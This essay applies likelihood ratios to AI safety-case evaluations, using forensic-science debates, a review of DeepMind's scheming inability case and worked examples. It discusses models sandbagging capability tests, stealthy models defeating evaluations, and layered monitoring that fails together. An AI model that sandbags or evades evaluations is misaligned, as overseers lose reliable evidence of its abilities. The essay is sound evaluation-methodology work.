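AI evaluators could make this mistake by testing many skills. Suppose a model can do half of the tasks in each of 40 skills, and testers give it five tasks per skill. It has a 1 in 32 chance of failing all five tasks in a given skill, so if a model without the skill always fails, five failures have a likelihood ratio of 32. But the model has a 72% chance of failing all five tasks in at least one skill. If the testers pick out that skill and claim the model lacks it, the severity of their claim is only 0.28.

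A defender of the likelihood ratio can answer that the claim deserved a low prior. If the model probably lacks only about one skill in 40, a likelihood ratio of 32 gives the claim a posterior probability of only 0.45. Mayo objects that the fault lies in the method of testing, not in the plausibility of the claim. The low prior gives a sensible answer, but only if reviewers remember to use it. A reviewer who starts with a prior of 0.5 because the testers singled out this skill will end up with a posterior of 0.97.

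Stopping rules cause a similar dispute. Testers who keep adding tasks until the results look conclusive are more likely to reach a wrong conclusion, which makes the test less severe, but the likelihood ratio depends only on the results they obtained. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) argues that severity matters to Bayesians in a different way, because specific and risky predictions increase how strong the evidence from a test can be expected to be. Karl Popper, who introduced the term "severity", also defined it without referring to how researchers choose their hypotheses. *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity* (Rubin, 2025) gives Popper's formula as P(E | C) / P(E), given background knowledge, which is Keynes's measure without the logarithm.

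Choosing the claim in advance removes part of the disagreement. If researchers fix two precise hypotheses beforehand and one of them is true, the probability of getting a likelihood ratio above 20 in favour of the false one is at most 1 in 20. Mayo points out that this guarantee fails if they choose a hypothesis to fit the data, or if either hypothesis is a mixture, as not-C usually is. Mayo therefore recommends reporting severity alongside the ratio, even if only in words. A report on an AI evaluation could state how many skills the testers examined, when they chose the claim, and which rival was hardest to rule out.

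## Combining results that overlap and choosing further evidence

Developers usually report a suite of tests, so a reviewer has to decide how strongly the combined results support a claim. The easy way is to multiply the likelihood ratios. Two failed projects with a ratio of 3.2 each would give a combined ratio of about 10. Turing's team in effect did this when they added their logarithmic scores.

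Multiplication is valid only if the results are conditionally independent, which means that once the truth of the claim is fixed, knowing one result tells you nothing about the other. For two results E₁ and E₂, this has to hold both when the claim is true and when it is false:

P(E₁ and E₂ | C) = P(E₁ | C) × P(E₂ | C)

P(E₁ and E₂ | not-C) = P(E₁ | not-C) × P(E₂ | not-C)

Dividing the first equation by the second gives the product of the two ratios. If either equation fails, the reviewer needs the chain rule, which is always valid:

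P(E₁ and E₂ | C) / P(E₁ and E₂ | not-C) = (P(E₁ | C) / P(E₁ | not-C)) × (P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | not-C and E₁))

The first factor is the ordinary likelihood ratio for E₁. The second is the likelihood ratio for E₂ given E₁. A third result would need a ratio given the first two, and so on. If testers accidentally list the same result twice, the second copy is certain given the first, whether or not the claim is true, so its ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence.

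### Eleven tasks that amount to about three

Google DeepMind's safety case included eleven tests of situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances and its ability to act on that knowledge. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that nine of the eleven followed the same pattern, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. One of the other two involved repairing a broken tool, and the other involved getting information from log files. The reviewers concluded that the suite contained about three distinct tests.

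An invented example shows how much overlap between tasks matters. Suppose each failed task has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the claim that the model lacks situational awareness. Eleven independent failures would give 1.5¹¹, or about 86, while three would give 1.5³, or about 3.4. A reviewer who starts at a probability of 0.5 would end at 0.99 in the first case and 0.77 in the second.

The lower figure treats the nine similar tasks as a single test, which is a little too strict. A model might fail one task through bad luck, but repeated failures make that explanation less likely. If each of the eight repeats had a ratio of 1.05 given the earlier failures, the total would be 5.0, and if each had a ratio of 1.1, it would be 7.2. The exact ratios are a matter of judgement, but any plausible choice gives a total much nearer to 3.4 than to 86.

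The repeats add so little because a model that has situational awareness but fails one of these tasks will probably fail the others for the same reason. The reviewers suggest that it might give up too easily or use tools badly. They also doubt that the safety case's five tests of stealth are independent, since several cover overlapping abilities.

### One cause behind several failures

In the software example, a capable model has a 20% chance of getting a bad test, which it always fails. It fails other tests 12.5% of the time. Suppose poor elicitation causes the bad tests, and the testers use the same prompt and tools for three projects. If the elicitation is poor for one project, it is poor for all three.

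Multiplying the ratios for three failures gives 3.2³, or about 32. But the probability that a capable model fails all three projects is

0.80 × 0.125³ + 0.20 × 1 = 0.0016 + 0.20 ≈ 0.20

A model without the ability fails all three with probability 0.95³, or 0.86, so the correct ratio is only about 4.3. From a prior of 0.5, the posterior is 0.81 instead of 0.97, and the chain rule explains the difference.

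| Failure | Chance of poor elicitation if the model is capable, before this result | Chance that a capable model fails this project | Ratio for this failure | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Second | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.34 | 4.25 |
| Third | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 4.25 |

If a capable model fails once, poor elicitation is already the most likely explanation. If it fails twice, poor elicitation is almost the only explanation left, so a third failure is as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one.

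Further failures can't raise the ratio above 5, because the numerator can't exceed 1 and the denominator can't fall below 0.20. More generally, if a rival explanation has probability q given not-C and would cause a failure on every test in the set, the ratio for the whole set can't exceed 1/q. For example, a 1% chance of sandbagging limits the ratio to 100.

The results in this example are independent given C, since models without the ability fail each project 95% of the time regardless of how they do on the others. The results are dependent only given not-C, so reviewers could easily overlook the dependence if they thought only about what happens when the claim is true.

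### What benchmark scores have in common

Two studies have measured how strongly benchmark scores correlate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 open models on 19 groups of reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Across pairs of groups, the correlation between the models' rankings averaged 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was as high as 0.93 for two groups that involved recalling attributes from lists, and as low as 0.11 for sports knowledge and a logic puzzle about liars.

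Bigger models tend to do better at everything, so Kearns also predicted each score from the model's size and correlated what was left over. The average correlation fell to 0.48. Kearns then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for the correlations. A single factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns suspects it is largely a stand-in for size.

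The largest factor's share also depended on how the analysis related scores to ability. It fell to 41% when Kearns used an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, whether or not the analysis included model size.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, studied more recent models on a commercial leaderboard. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. Among the 96 configurations with all twelve scores, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first of three factors explained 74.5% of the shared variance. Adjusting for release date reduced its share to 59.6%, but the estimate of this drop was so uncertain that the true drop could be zero.

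Four of the twelve were what Zhu calls economic benchmarks, which are meant to represent paid work or multi-step use of tools. They did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. But when Zhu hid one of them and predicted it from the other eleven, a three-factor summary of the eleven explained 81% of the variance in the hidden scores, compared with 77% for their plain average. With a different family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well, the plain average predicted better. So the twelve benchmarks come close to measuring one thing.

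A reviewer may still be able to multiply the ratios for two such benchmarks, because results that are correlated across models can be independent once we know whether the claim is true. Suppose that 500 models can complete software projects and 500 can't, and that all of them are tested well. The capable models fail any given project 12.5% of the time and the others 95% of the time, independently of their other results. Across the 1,000 models, failures on two projects have a correlation of 0.68. This correlation arises only because some models have the ability and others don't, which is also why the test is informative. Multiplying is still exactly right, and two failures give a ratio of 7.6 × 7.6, or 58.

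How much two results overlap as evidence depends on their correlation among models that have the ability and, separately, among models that lack it. Kearns's adjustment compares models of similar size, but those models may still differ in ability. The remaining 0.48 could be due partly to such differences and partly to the test format, since all 19 groups were multiple choice and ran on the same testing software.

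A general factor does distort the combined result when the claim is about a specific ability. Suppose the claim is that a model lacks situational awareness. Among models that have it, half are strong agents that fail 10% of the tasks and half are mediocre agents that fail 80%, for an average of 45%. If models without it fail 95%, one failure favors the claim by a ratio of 2.1, and multiplying the ratios for three failures gives 9.4. But a mediocre agent is likely to fail all three tasks, so the correct ratio is 3.3. The failures share a cause, the model's general skill, even though none of the tests is flawed. Testers can check for this by adding tasks that are just as hard but don't require situational awareness. If the model passes those, a lack of general skill is a less likely reason for its other failures.

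### Putting the shared causes in a network

When several causes overlap, the arithmetic soon becomes hard to do by hand. A Bayesian network is a diagram that organises the calculation. Each node stands for an uncertain fact, and an arrow runs from one fact to another that depends on it directly. Each node also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. For the three software projects, the diagram would have one node for the model's ability, one for the quality of the elicitation, and one for each result, with arrows from the first two nodes to each of the other three. Software can then use the observed results to calculate the probabilities for the remaining nodes.

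This network needs 14 numbers: a prior for each of the two causes, and four failure probabilities for each project. A table covering every combination of the five facts would need 31. With eleven projects, the network would need 46 numbers and the table 8,191. The network needs fewer because some arrows are missing. Each missing arrow is an assumption that one fact doesn't directly affect another, and the person who draws the diagram has to defend that assumption.

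*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example from conventional software in which engineers derive both a program and its test oracle from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, the program is more likely to be wrong, and the oracle very probably is too, so it may miss the program's mistakes. In the paper's network, a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one 33% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3.0 in favour of correctness.

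However, the 33% doesn't follow from the tables they print, which give 14% and a ratio of 7.2. A result of 33% requires an incorrect program to get past a faulty oracle with probability 0.86, but the table gives 0.30. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their numbers were "plucked from the air", so the discrepancy doesn't affect their point, but it shows how sensitive a network can be, since changing one entry more than doubles the ratio.

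Bloomfield and Rushby value networks mainly for trying out changes. For example, they add a check that the specification is easy to test. If engineers insist on this before testing, the share of incorrect programs that pass falls from 33% to 13% by Bloomfield and Rushby's figures, or from 14% to 8% by the printed tables. In both versions, improving the specification is worth the effort. But no software can produce a network from a written safety argument. They call drawing one "a creative act" and recommend it only for the parts of an argument with complicated dependencies.

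In simpler cases, a reviewer can calculate how much overlap could change the combined confidence. Suppose two pieces of evidence would each alone make a reviewer 49% confident in a claim. Together they give 49% if they remove exactly the same doubts, 74% if they are independent, and 98% if they remove entirely different doubts. The range is much narrower for strong evidence. If testing alone gives 95% confidence and static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, alone gives 90%, together they give at least 95%, and 99.5% if they are independent.

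Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose that the reviewer is only 90% sure that the two methods are independent. They multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. This treats overlap as if it destroyed both pieces of evidence. If the methods overlap, the reviewer still has the 95% from testing, so the combined confidence should be at least 0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95%, or about 99%.

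Evaluators with results from many models and tasks can estimate some shared effects from the data instead of relying on judgment. UK AISI's *HiBayES* is a statistical framework for evaluation results with this layered structure. It can't reveal a fault that affected every test, though, because there would be no unaffected results for comparison.

### Which test to add next

The chain rule also helps testers choose what to do after the first results are in. Bloomfield and Rushby derive a rule for this by writing the probability that C, E₁ and E₂ are all true in two ways:

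P(C and E₁ and E₂) = P(C | E₁ and E₂) × P(E₂ | E₁) × P(E₁)

P(C and E₁ and E₂) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) × P(C | E₁) × P(E₁)

The right-hand sides must be equal. Cancelling P(E₁) and rearranging gives

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the new evidence raises the probability of the claim, which is Keynes's measure without the logarithm. The right side is large if E₂ would be surprising given the old evidence alone, but not given both the old evidence and the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that has already passed many tests. Another pass would not be surprising, so they recommend a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis.

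A surprising result supports a claim only if the claim makes that result more likely. A model printing a particular ten-digit number is very surprising given the old evidence, but it is just as surprising given the claim, so the factor is 1 and the result doesn't support the claim.

In the software example, a reviewer who started at 50% is 76% sure that the model lacks the ability after one failed project. The testers could set another project in the same way, have a different team prepare the prompt and tools from scratch, or use a set-up known to bring out the ability in models that have it. The table shows how strong the evidence from a second failure would be in each case.

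| Set-up for the second project | Chance that a capable model fails, given the first failure | Chance of failure given the first failure alone | Factor | New probability of inability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.81 |
| A different team's, with its own 20% chance of poor elicitation | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.20 | 0.91 |
| One known to be good | 0.125 | 0.75 | 1.26 | 0.96 |

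The factors all look small because a probability of 0.76 can rise by a factor of at most 1.32. The likelihood ratios for the second failure, 1.3, 3.2 and 7.6, show the difference more clearly.

The middle row is probably too optimistic, because two teams in the same field tend to share habits, and some models may be hard for anyone to prompt well. Testers can get closer to the bottom row by training the model on correct demonstrations, which restored the scores of the sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' experiment.

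The better set-ups are also more likely to show that the reviewer is wrong. With a set-up known to be good, the model has a 25% chance of completing the second project, and if it does, the probability that it lacks the ability drops to 0.15. With the original set-up, the chance is only 11%, and success would lower the probability only to 0.35.

### Evidence from inside the model

Examining what happens inside an AI model is the closest equivalent to static analysis. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence concerns what a model does, representational evidence concerns what information its internal activity encodes, and mechanistic evidence concerns whether the model uses that information. Researchers get mechanistic evidence by changing something inside the model and checking whether its behaviour changes.

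*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* (ICML 2026) argues that behavioural evidence is weaker for language models than for people. The argument concerns hypotheses about what a system represents and computes when it does a task. Calculating the likelihood of a result under such a hypothesis requires averaging over auxiliary factors, which affect performance but are not part of the ability.

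Psychologists know a good deal about the auxiliary factors that affect people's performance, such as attention, motivation and the limits of working memory. Research on the mind, the brain and evolution also narrows down how a person might plausibly be doing a task. Neither kind of knowledge is available for language models. Their scores can depend on the format of the prompt, how the software splits text into pieces, or what was in the training data, and nobody has a good prior over the strategies a model might have learned. Many hypotheses therefore fit the same behaviour about equally well.

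Suppose that, in the software example, the auxiliary factors would stop a capable person on 5% of tests but a capable model on 50%. A failure would then be stronger evidence that the person lacks the ability (a ratio of 5.6) than that the model does (a ratio of 1.7).

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans* (2026) compares models' choices with known patterns in human choices and with a theory of human cognition. It concludes that if models and humans choose differently, their mechanisms differ, but that similar choices don't show that the mechanisms are the same, because other theories may predict the same choices. It argues that identifying the process will probably require evidence from inside the models.

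The argument is strongest for claims that name a process. Someone who claims only that a model can't complete certain projects doesn't need to know how it would complete them, but the auxiliary factors still matter because they are among the rival explanations that make up P(E | not-C). Behaviour alone also can't always distinguish a lack of ability from a decision not to use it. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case raised this objection to the tests of situational awareness. A model that left the configuration file alone might not have understood its situation, or might have understood it and chosen not to act. The reviewers noted that the safety case didn't use methods for examining the model's internal states.

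Even fairly poor internal evidence could be worth more than another failed test. Suppose that, after the three failed projects, researchers look for an internal sign of the ability that appears in 60% of models that have the ability and 10% of those that don't. If they don't find it, the likelihood ratio in favor of the model lacking the ability is 0.90 / 0.40, or 2.25. This raises the total from about 4.3 to 9.6, whereas a fourth failed project would not have changed it.

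This calculation assumes that poor elicitation doesn't also hide the internal sign of the ability. But a model that has misunderstood its instructions may not be using the ability, so researchers who examine its internal activity during the failed projects might find nothing even if the model has it.

It also assumes that somebody knows the 60% and 10% figures. To estimate them, researchers need one set of models that definitely have the ability and another that definitely lack it, and they usually have to sort the models by behaviour. The blue team in the sandbagging experiment had internal evidence against Cedar but didn't rely on it.

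A model can encode information it never uses, so finding the information doesn't prove that the model has the ability. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods which match internal features to everyday psychological categories are too fragile to support the conclusions people want from them. It recommends combining them with severe tests of behaviour in many contexts. For example, a researcher who labels a feature "deception" needs to show that it appears when the model deceives, and not whenever the model writes about lying.

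Failing to find a mechanism is also weak evidence if the researcher looked only for the human one. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's strategy as not genuinely competent because it differs from ours. They also warn against overlooking auxiliary factors that make a competent model fail, so they see risks in relying carelessly on either behavioral or mechanistic evidence.

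There is little internal evidence to use yet. *Agentic Large Language Models* finds that behavioural evidence dominates everywhere. For language models alone, the internal evidence is strongest on whether they build a model of the world, but only in narrow domains such as board games. For models that work as agents, it is mostly absent, and many inability claims in safety cases are about agents.

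Internal evidence is therefore less useful in current practice than in principle. For now, it is mainly useful for ruling out a specific rival explanation that further tests can't, such as sandbagging, and only if researchers have already tried the method on models whose abilities they know. Without that check, a new test with better elicitation is usually safer.

### Failure rates of one in a billion

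Even a large and varied set of tests could not establish some claims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that if a system could cause severe harm, engineers typically have to show that its probability of failure is around one in a billion. In conventional industries, no known method can show this by black-box testing alone, that is, by examining only a system's inputs and outputs, as behavioural evaluations do. The reviewers attribute this to the amount of evidence required and to doubts about the assumptions behind the statistics.

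The first reason is the number of tests required. If a system fails once in a billion uses, the probability that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ, which falls to 5% only when n reaches about 3 billion. Rejecting a failure rate of one in a billion at the usual 5% level therefore takes roughly 3 billion tests without a failure. At one test a minute, that would take 5,700 years. AI developers can test faster than aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once, and 10,000 copies would finish in about seven months.

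Running parallel copies doesn't address the second reason. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and represent real use. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the tests missed a problem that makes the true failure rate one in a million. That possibility alone adds 0.001 × 0.000001, or one in a billion, to the overall probability of failure, which is the entire allowance. To meet the target, the developer would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the tests were representative, and running more of the same tests can't establish that.

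The reviewers add that stealth evaluations are useful for only a limited time, because a model that becomes stealthy enough will defeat them. Google DeepMind's safety case did not explain how anyone would know when a model had become that stealthy.

The one-in-a-billion target comes from other industries, and a decision about a particular AI system might call for a less strict one. A developer could also try to meet the target by adding protections such as monitoring and human review, so that no single test has to provide such strong evidence. Three protections that each fail once in a thousand times would all fail together once in a billion times only if their failures were independent. If a single cause, such as a stolen password, disables all three once in a million times, the combined failure rate is about a thousand times the target.

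## Why the result is reported in words

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case ended each assessment with a category instead of a likelihood ratio. The five categories were strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. The chosen category shows how much more they would expect the test results if the claim were true than if it were false. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* doesn't give ranges of the ratio for these categories, so a reader can't tell whether "moderate" means a ratio of 4 or 40.

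The scale has three grades for evidence that supports a claim and only one for evidence against it. In the software example, a completed project counts against the inability claim by a factor of 14, but a result that counted against it by a factor of 1.1 would also be graded "disconfirmation". "Mixed or neutral" could describe a test that can't tell capable models from incapable ones, or a set of informative results that cancel out. The reviewer therefore has to explain how strong a disconfirmation is and which kind of "mixed or neutral" result they found.

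The categories describe how strongly a result favors a claim over its alternative, not how probable the claim is. For example, if "strong" evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20, it raises the probability of an inability claim with a prior of 0.02 only to 0.29. If "weak" evidence has a ratio of 1.5, it raises the probability of another claim with a prior of 0.95 to 0.97. A manager who read "strong confirmation" as "almost certainly true" would trust the first claim more, although it is much less probable than the second.

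This mistake is easy to make. Bloomfield and Rushby blame errors about the disease test on confusing probability with support, and they explain a well-known experiment about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, in the same way. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People who confuse probability with support when they answer a question may also do so when they read a report.

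The reviewers said they withheld numbers because the likelihoods are highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlap, and the main disputes concern validity and transfer.

### Subjective likelihoods

In the software example, the ratio depends heavily on how many capable models would get a bad test, for instance because of a weak prompt. Nobody has measured that share. Suppose one assessor puts it at 5% and another at 60%. They agree that capable models fail 12.5% of good tests and all bad ones, and that incapable models fail 95% of tests. Their figures for P(E | not-C) are

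0.95 × 0.125 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.17

0.40 × 0.125 + 0.60 × 1 = 0.65

which give ratios of 5.6 and 1.5. From a prior of 0.5, one assessor ends up 85% sure that the model lacks the ability and the other 59% sure.

A single ratio of 3.2 would hide this disagreement, and so would the word "weak" on its own. If one assessor wrote "moderate" and the other "weak", a reader couldn't tell whether they disagreed about the test or about what the words mean. A range of 1.5 to 5.6 is more informative, especially if the report also gives the two shares behind it. LRCFS's *Communicating uncertainty*, a guide from a forensic research centre in Dundee, describes a consensus that forensic experts should give a ratio, a range of ratios or an equivalent verbal statement. In its example of a range, the recovered fibres give 10 to 100 times more support to one account of events than to another.

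Someone would have to choose the ends of a range. If they chose 1% and 90% as the shares of capable models that would get a bad test, the range would be 1.04 to 7.1, and the test result doesn't rule out either share. A reader may also assume that the true value must lie inside the range. The calculation does show that the failure favours the inability claim unless more than about 94% of capable models would get a bad test, and that it favours the claim by a factor of at most 7.6.

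Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners, some of whom doubted that anyone can reliably turn qualitative information into single numbers. That is a fair objection to a single ratio, and the reviewers declined to give one. The objection is weaker against a range, and it doesn't favour words, because an assessor who picks a word relies on the same uncertain judgement. Words are the better choice when the assessors can't defend any range narrow enough to be useful.

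### What vague likelihoods still allow

Evidence can still be useful when its likelihoods are vague or disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic points out that evidence affects hypotheses through the ratio of the likelihoods, so people can disagree about both likelihoods and still agree on the ratio. An assessor who chose 0.60 and 0.19 for the failed project would get nearly the same ratio as one who chose 0.95 and 0.30.

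If the ratios differ too, the entry represents a vague judgement as a set of precise ones, covering every value the person considers reasonable. A community's set covers every value that any member accepts. Members can still agree about which hypothesis the evidence favours if their ratios meet what the entry calls the Directional Agreement Condition. The condition requires that if a possible result gives one member a ratio above 1, it gives all members a ratio above 1, and likewise for ratios below 1. For each possible result, the members' ratios must also be either all close to 1 or all quite far from it.

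The two software assessors meet most of this condition. Both think a failure supports the inability claim and a completed project would count against it. However, 1.5 is arguably close to 1 and 5.6 is not, so they agree on the direction of the evidence but not on whether it matters much.

More evidence can bring such people closer to agreement. According to a theorem described in the entry, everyone who meets the condition will very probably come to reject a false hypothesis, given enough tests that distinguish it from the true one. But the theorem doesn't help when rival hypotheses predict the same results. A capable model that is always given a bad test produces the same results as an incapable model, or very nearly the same. If the testers repeated the project twice more with the same set-up, whether flawed or sound, and the model failed both times, the assessors' ratios would be 16.5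 and 1.4, further apart than before.

A different test would be more informative. If the model failed a second project in a set-up known to be good, both assessors would multiply their ratios by 7.6, giving totals of 43 and 11. Their probabilities of inability would then be 0.98 and 0.92. They would still disagree about the first test, but that disagreement would hardly affect their conclusion.

### Overlapping evidence

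Words can't be multiplied, so a reviewer who uses them avoids the mistake of multiplying ratios for tests that overlap. The reviewer still has to decide how much the repeated tests add. In the earlier example, the invented ratios for the eleven tests of situational awareness came to 86 if the tests were independent and about 3.4 if they were equivalent to only three independent tests. A reviewer who writes "moderate confirmation" has settled on a value in or near that range, but readers can't tell which one.

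The reviewers explained why they did not count the eleven overlapping tasks as eleven independent pieces of evidence. This explanation would have been just as useful next to a number. The Stanford entry similarly suggests treating results that depend on one another as one extended experiment. A reviewer can do this in words by giving the whole group one category. If every test gets its own category, a reader who sees "weak confirmation" eleven times may well conclude that the total evidence is strong.

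Overlap is therefore a reason to avoid careless multiplication, whether on paper or in a reader's head. It is only a modest reason to avoid numbers, because an assessor can also estimate a range for the whole group of results.

### Disputes about validity and transfer

The reviewers expected people to disagree mainly about whether the tasks represented the abilities in the safety case and whether the results carried over to deployment. Adding up the scores more precisely would settle neither question. This is their most persuasive reason for using words, although numbers can also express such disputes. In the software example, for instance, the ratio for the same failure falls from 7.6 for a claim about the test set-up to 1.6 for a claim about deployed systems.

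A number is easiest to defend for the narrow claim, but that claim is seldom the one that matters. Forensic scientists know this problem, and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) discusses it in its 2015 guideline on evaluative reports, which describe how strongly findings support one account of events over another. In one example, investigators find a large quantity of a woman's DNA on a suspect's hands. The prosecution alleges sexual assault, and the suspect says the DNA came from innocent social contact.

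A scientist could calculate a huge ratio for the claim that the DNA is hers and not a stranger's, but the dispute is about how it got there, not whose it is. The scientist may have little data on how DNA transfers and how long it lasts. ENFSI considers it inappropriate to answer the easier question instead for lack of data, because a court might take the huge ratio as extremely strong support for the alleged assault. According to training slides hosted by NIST, the US standards institute, a small ratio on the right question can be worth more than a large one on the wrong question.

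A precise ratio for "the model failed these stealth tasks because it is bad at them" could mislead people deciding whether to deploy the model in the same way. So could the words "strong confirmation", if readers forgot which claim they applied to. The reviewers guarded against this by grading the narrow and broad claims separately, and they gave the broad ones weaker grades.

The two team members who did the grading found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs "were not directly useful". This suggests that most of the value was in the reasoning they had to write down, which they would have needed with numbers too.

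### Using numbers to check the words

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer numbers but don't require them. They ask only that the written justification consider how far the evidence raises confidence in the claim or distinguishes it from other claims. They advise against treating any numerical score as a rigid criterion, but recommend refining verbal judgements with "what if" experiments, in which assessors try out numbers and see what follows.

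Suppose an assessor calls the failed software project "moderate" evidence, on a scale where moderate starts at a ratio of 10. For the ratio to reach 10, capable models must fail no more than 9.5% of the time. But the assessor has already accepted that they fail 12.5% of the time even when the test is good, so the assessor must either lower the grade or explain why capable models are more reliable than that. This check improves the report even if the numbers are left out of it.

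Numbers can even show that evidence counts against a claim it seems to support. Bloomfield and Rushby retell an example from I. J. Good in which we know that we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is a black raven. Most people would call this weak evidence that all ravens in our world are black. But picking a black raven is about ten times as probable in the world with the white raven, so the ratio for "all ravens are black" is about 0.1.

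Words are enough for judging the weight of the evidence, but Bloomfield and Rushby require a numerical estimate of P(C | E) to calculate confidence in a whole safety case. The case still had too many unresolved objections for the reviewers to reach that stage.

### How forensic scientists handle the same choice

ENFSI also allows scientists to report in words, but they have to work out the likelihood ratio first. The guideline offers this scale as an illustration:

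| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first account over the alternative |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2–10 | Weak |
| 10–100 | Moderate |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

The word has to follow from the ratio "and not the reverse", and the report must indicate the ratio's order of magnitude. When published data are lacking, scientists may rely on experience, but they still have to write each probability as a number between 0 and 1, not as a term such as "rare" or "frequent", and record its basis. ENFSI holds that no proper evaluation is possible if a scientist knows too little to assign a ratio. The North American working group on DNA analysis, SWGDAM, likewise recommends that experts never give the verbal grade without the number. By these standards, the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety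 case should have given ratios or no grades.

The English Court of Appeal took nearly the opposite view in *R v T* (2010). Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011) explain the case in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*. A jury had convicted T of murder, partly because marks at the scene matched his Nike trainers. The expert had calculated a ratio from four features of the shoes. About 20% of the shoes in a forensic laboratory's database had the same sole pattern, which gave a ratio of 5. He used 10 for size and 2 for wear, while damage added almost nothing. Multiplied together, these came to about 100, so his report said there was "moderate" scientific support for the view that T's shoes had made the marks, without mentioning any of the figures.

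At the trial, the expert answered questions with different data. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole, about 3% of them in T's size, while people in the UK had bought about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. *Bayesianism Not Banned in Britain* (2011), a blog post that defends the court's decision, gives a ratio of 13,200 from these figures, which would be "very strong" support on the expert's own scale. The jury had therefore heard a cautious verbal rating along with figures that suggested much stronger evidence against T.

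The court allowed T's appeal. It held that concealing the calculation was "simply wrong in principle" and that experts should not use such formulas for footwear. The sales figures left out counterfeits and one large retailer, and nobody could measure how fashion or a local discount affected which shoes people wore in an area. An expert could say that a shoe "could have made" a mark, and could sometimes go further based on experience, but could not use a likelihood ratio.

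Redmayne and colleagues welcome the demand for openness and reject the rest. They point out that any other shoe with that sole "could have made" the mark too, and that jurors may assume an expert wouldn't mention this unless it was important. They cite the case of Barry George, who was convicted of shooting the television presenter Jill Dando. Finding a particle of firearm residue in his pocket turned out to be equally probable whether or not he had fired the gun, so the likelihood ratio was 1. Saying that the particle "could have come" from the gun would have been true but badly misleading.

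The blog post replies that the numbers in *R v T* were largely for show. The forensic service told the court that examiners based their judgements on experience and used the numerical approach to make those judgements consistent. If so, the calculation made a personal opinion look like a measurement. The post also notes that the ratio depended on the choice of alternative. It would have been close to 1 if the alternative had been another equally worn pair of shoes of the same model and size.

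According to *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012), the court in *R v South* (2011) later let a footwear expert express in words a ratio whose exact value was uncertain. But the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Dlugosz, R v Pickering & R v MDS* (2013) quotes an earlier ruling that the sliding scale of expressions used in fields such as facial mapping has no scientific basis in the sense of a numerical scale.

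Evidence from AI evaluations is more like shoeprint evidence than DNA evidence. Geneticists can estimate how common a DNA profile is, but there is no survey of how often testers fail to bring out an ability that a model has. The English court's worry about false precision therefore applies to people reviewing AI evaluations, and so does its demand that experts disclose how they reached their conclusions. ENFSI's approach meets that demand better than a ban on ratios does, because another expert can dispute a figure of 20% much more easily than the word "moderate" alone.

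Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at NIST, raised the deeper objection in 2017 that Bayes' rule doesn't justify putting an expert's ratio into someone else's calculation, because it only tells people how to update their own beliefs using their own likelihoods. They proposed that experts show how the ratio changes across a range of reasonable assumptions. In an AI safety case, a company or regulator therefore shouldn't simply adopt the reviewers' ratio or category. It needs to see their assumptions so that it can replace the ones it doesn't share.

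### Objections to words

Without agreed thresholds, words also make it hard to compare reviewers. Redmayne and colleagues warn that one cautious expert's "moderate support" could be another's "very strong support". Reviewers could publish a scale, even an imperfect one. In what appears to be a draft of its guidelines, SWGDAM describes verbal scales as conventions reached by consensus. ENFSI treats the boundaries on its scale as indicative, since a ratio of 999 hardly differs from one of 1,001.

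AI reviewers couldn't use the forensic scale unchanged, though. Even a 1% chance of sandbagging limits the ratio to 100, so evidence from failed tests could never rate higher than "moderate" on ENFSI's scale, and nearly all the differences between good and bad evaluations would fall within the bottom two grades. A scale for AI would need smaller steps, perhaps with boundaries at 3, 10 and 30.

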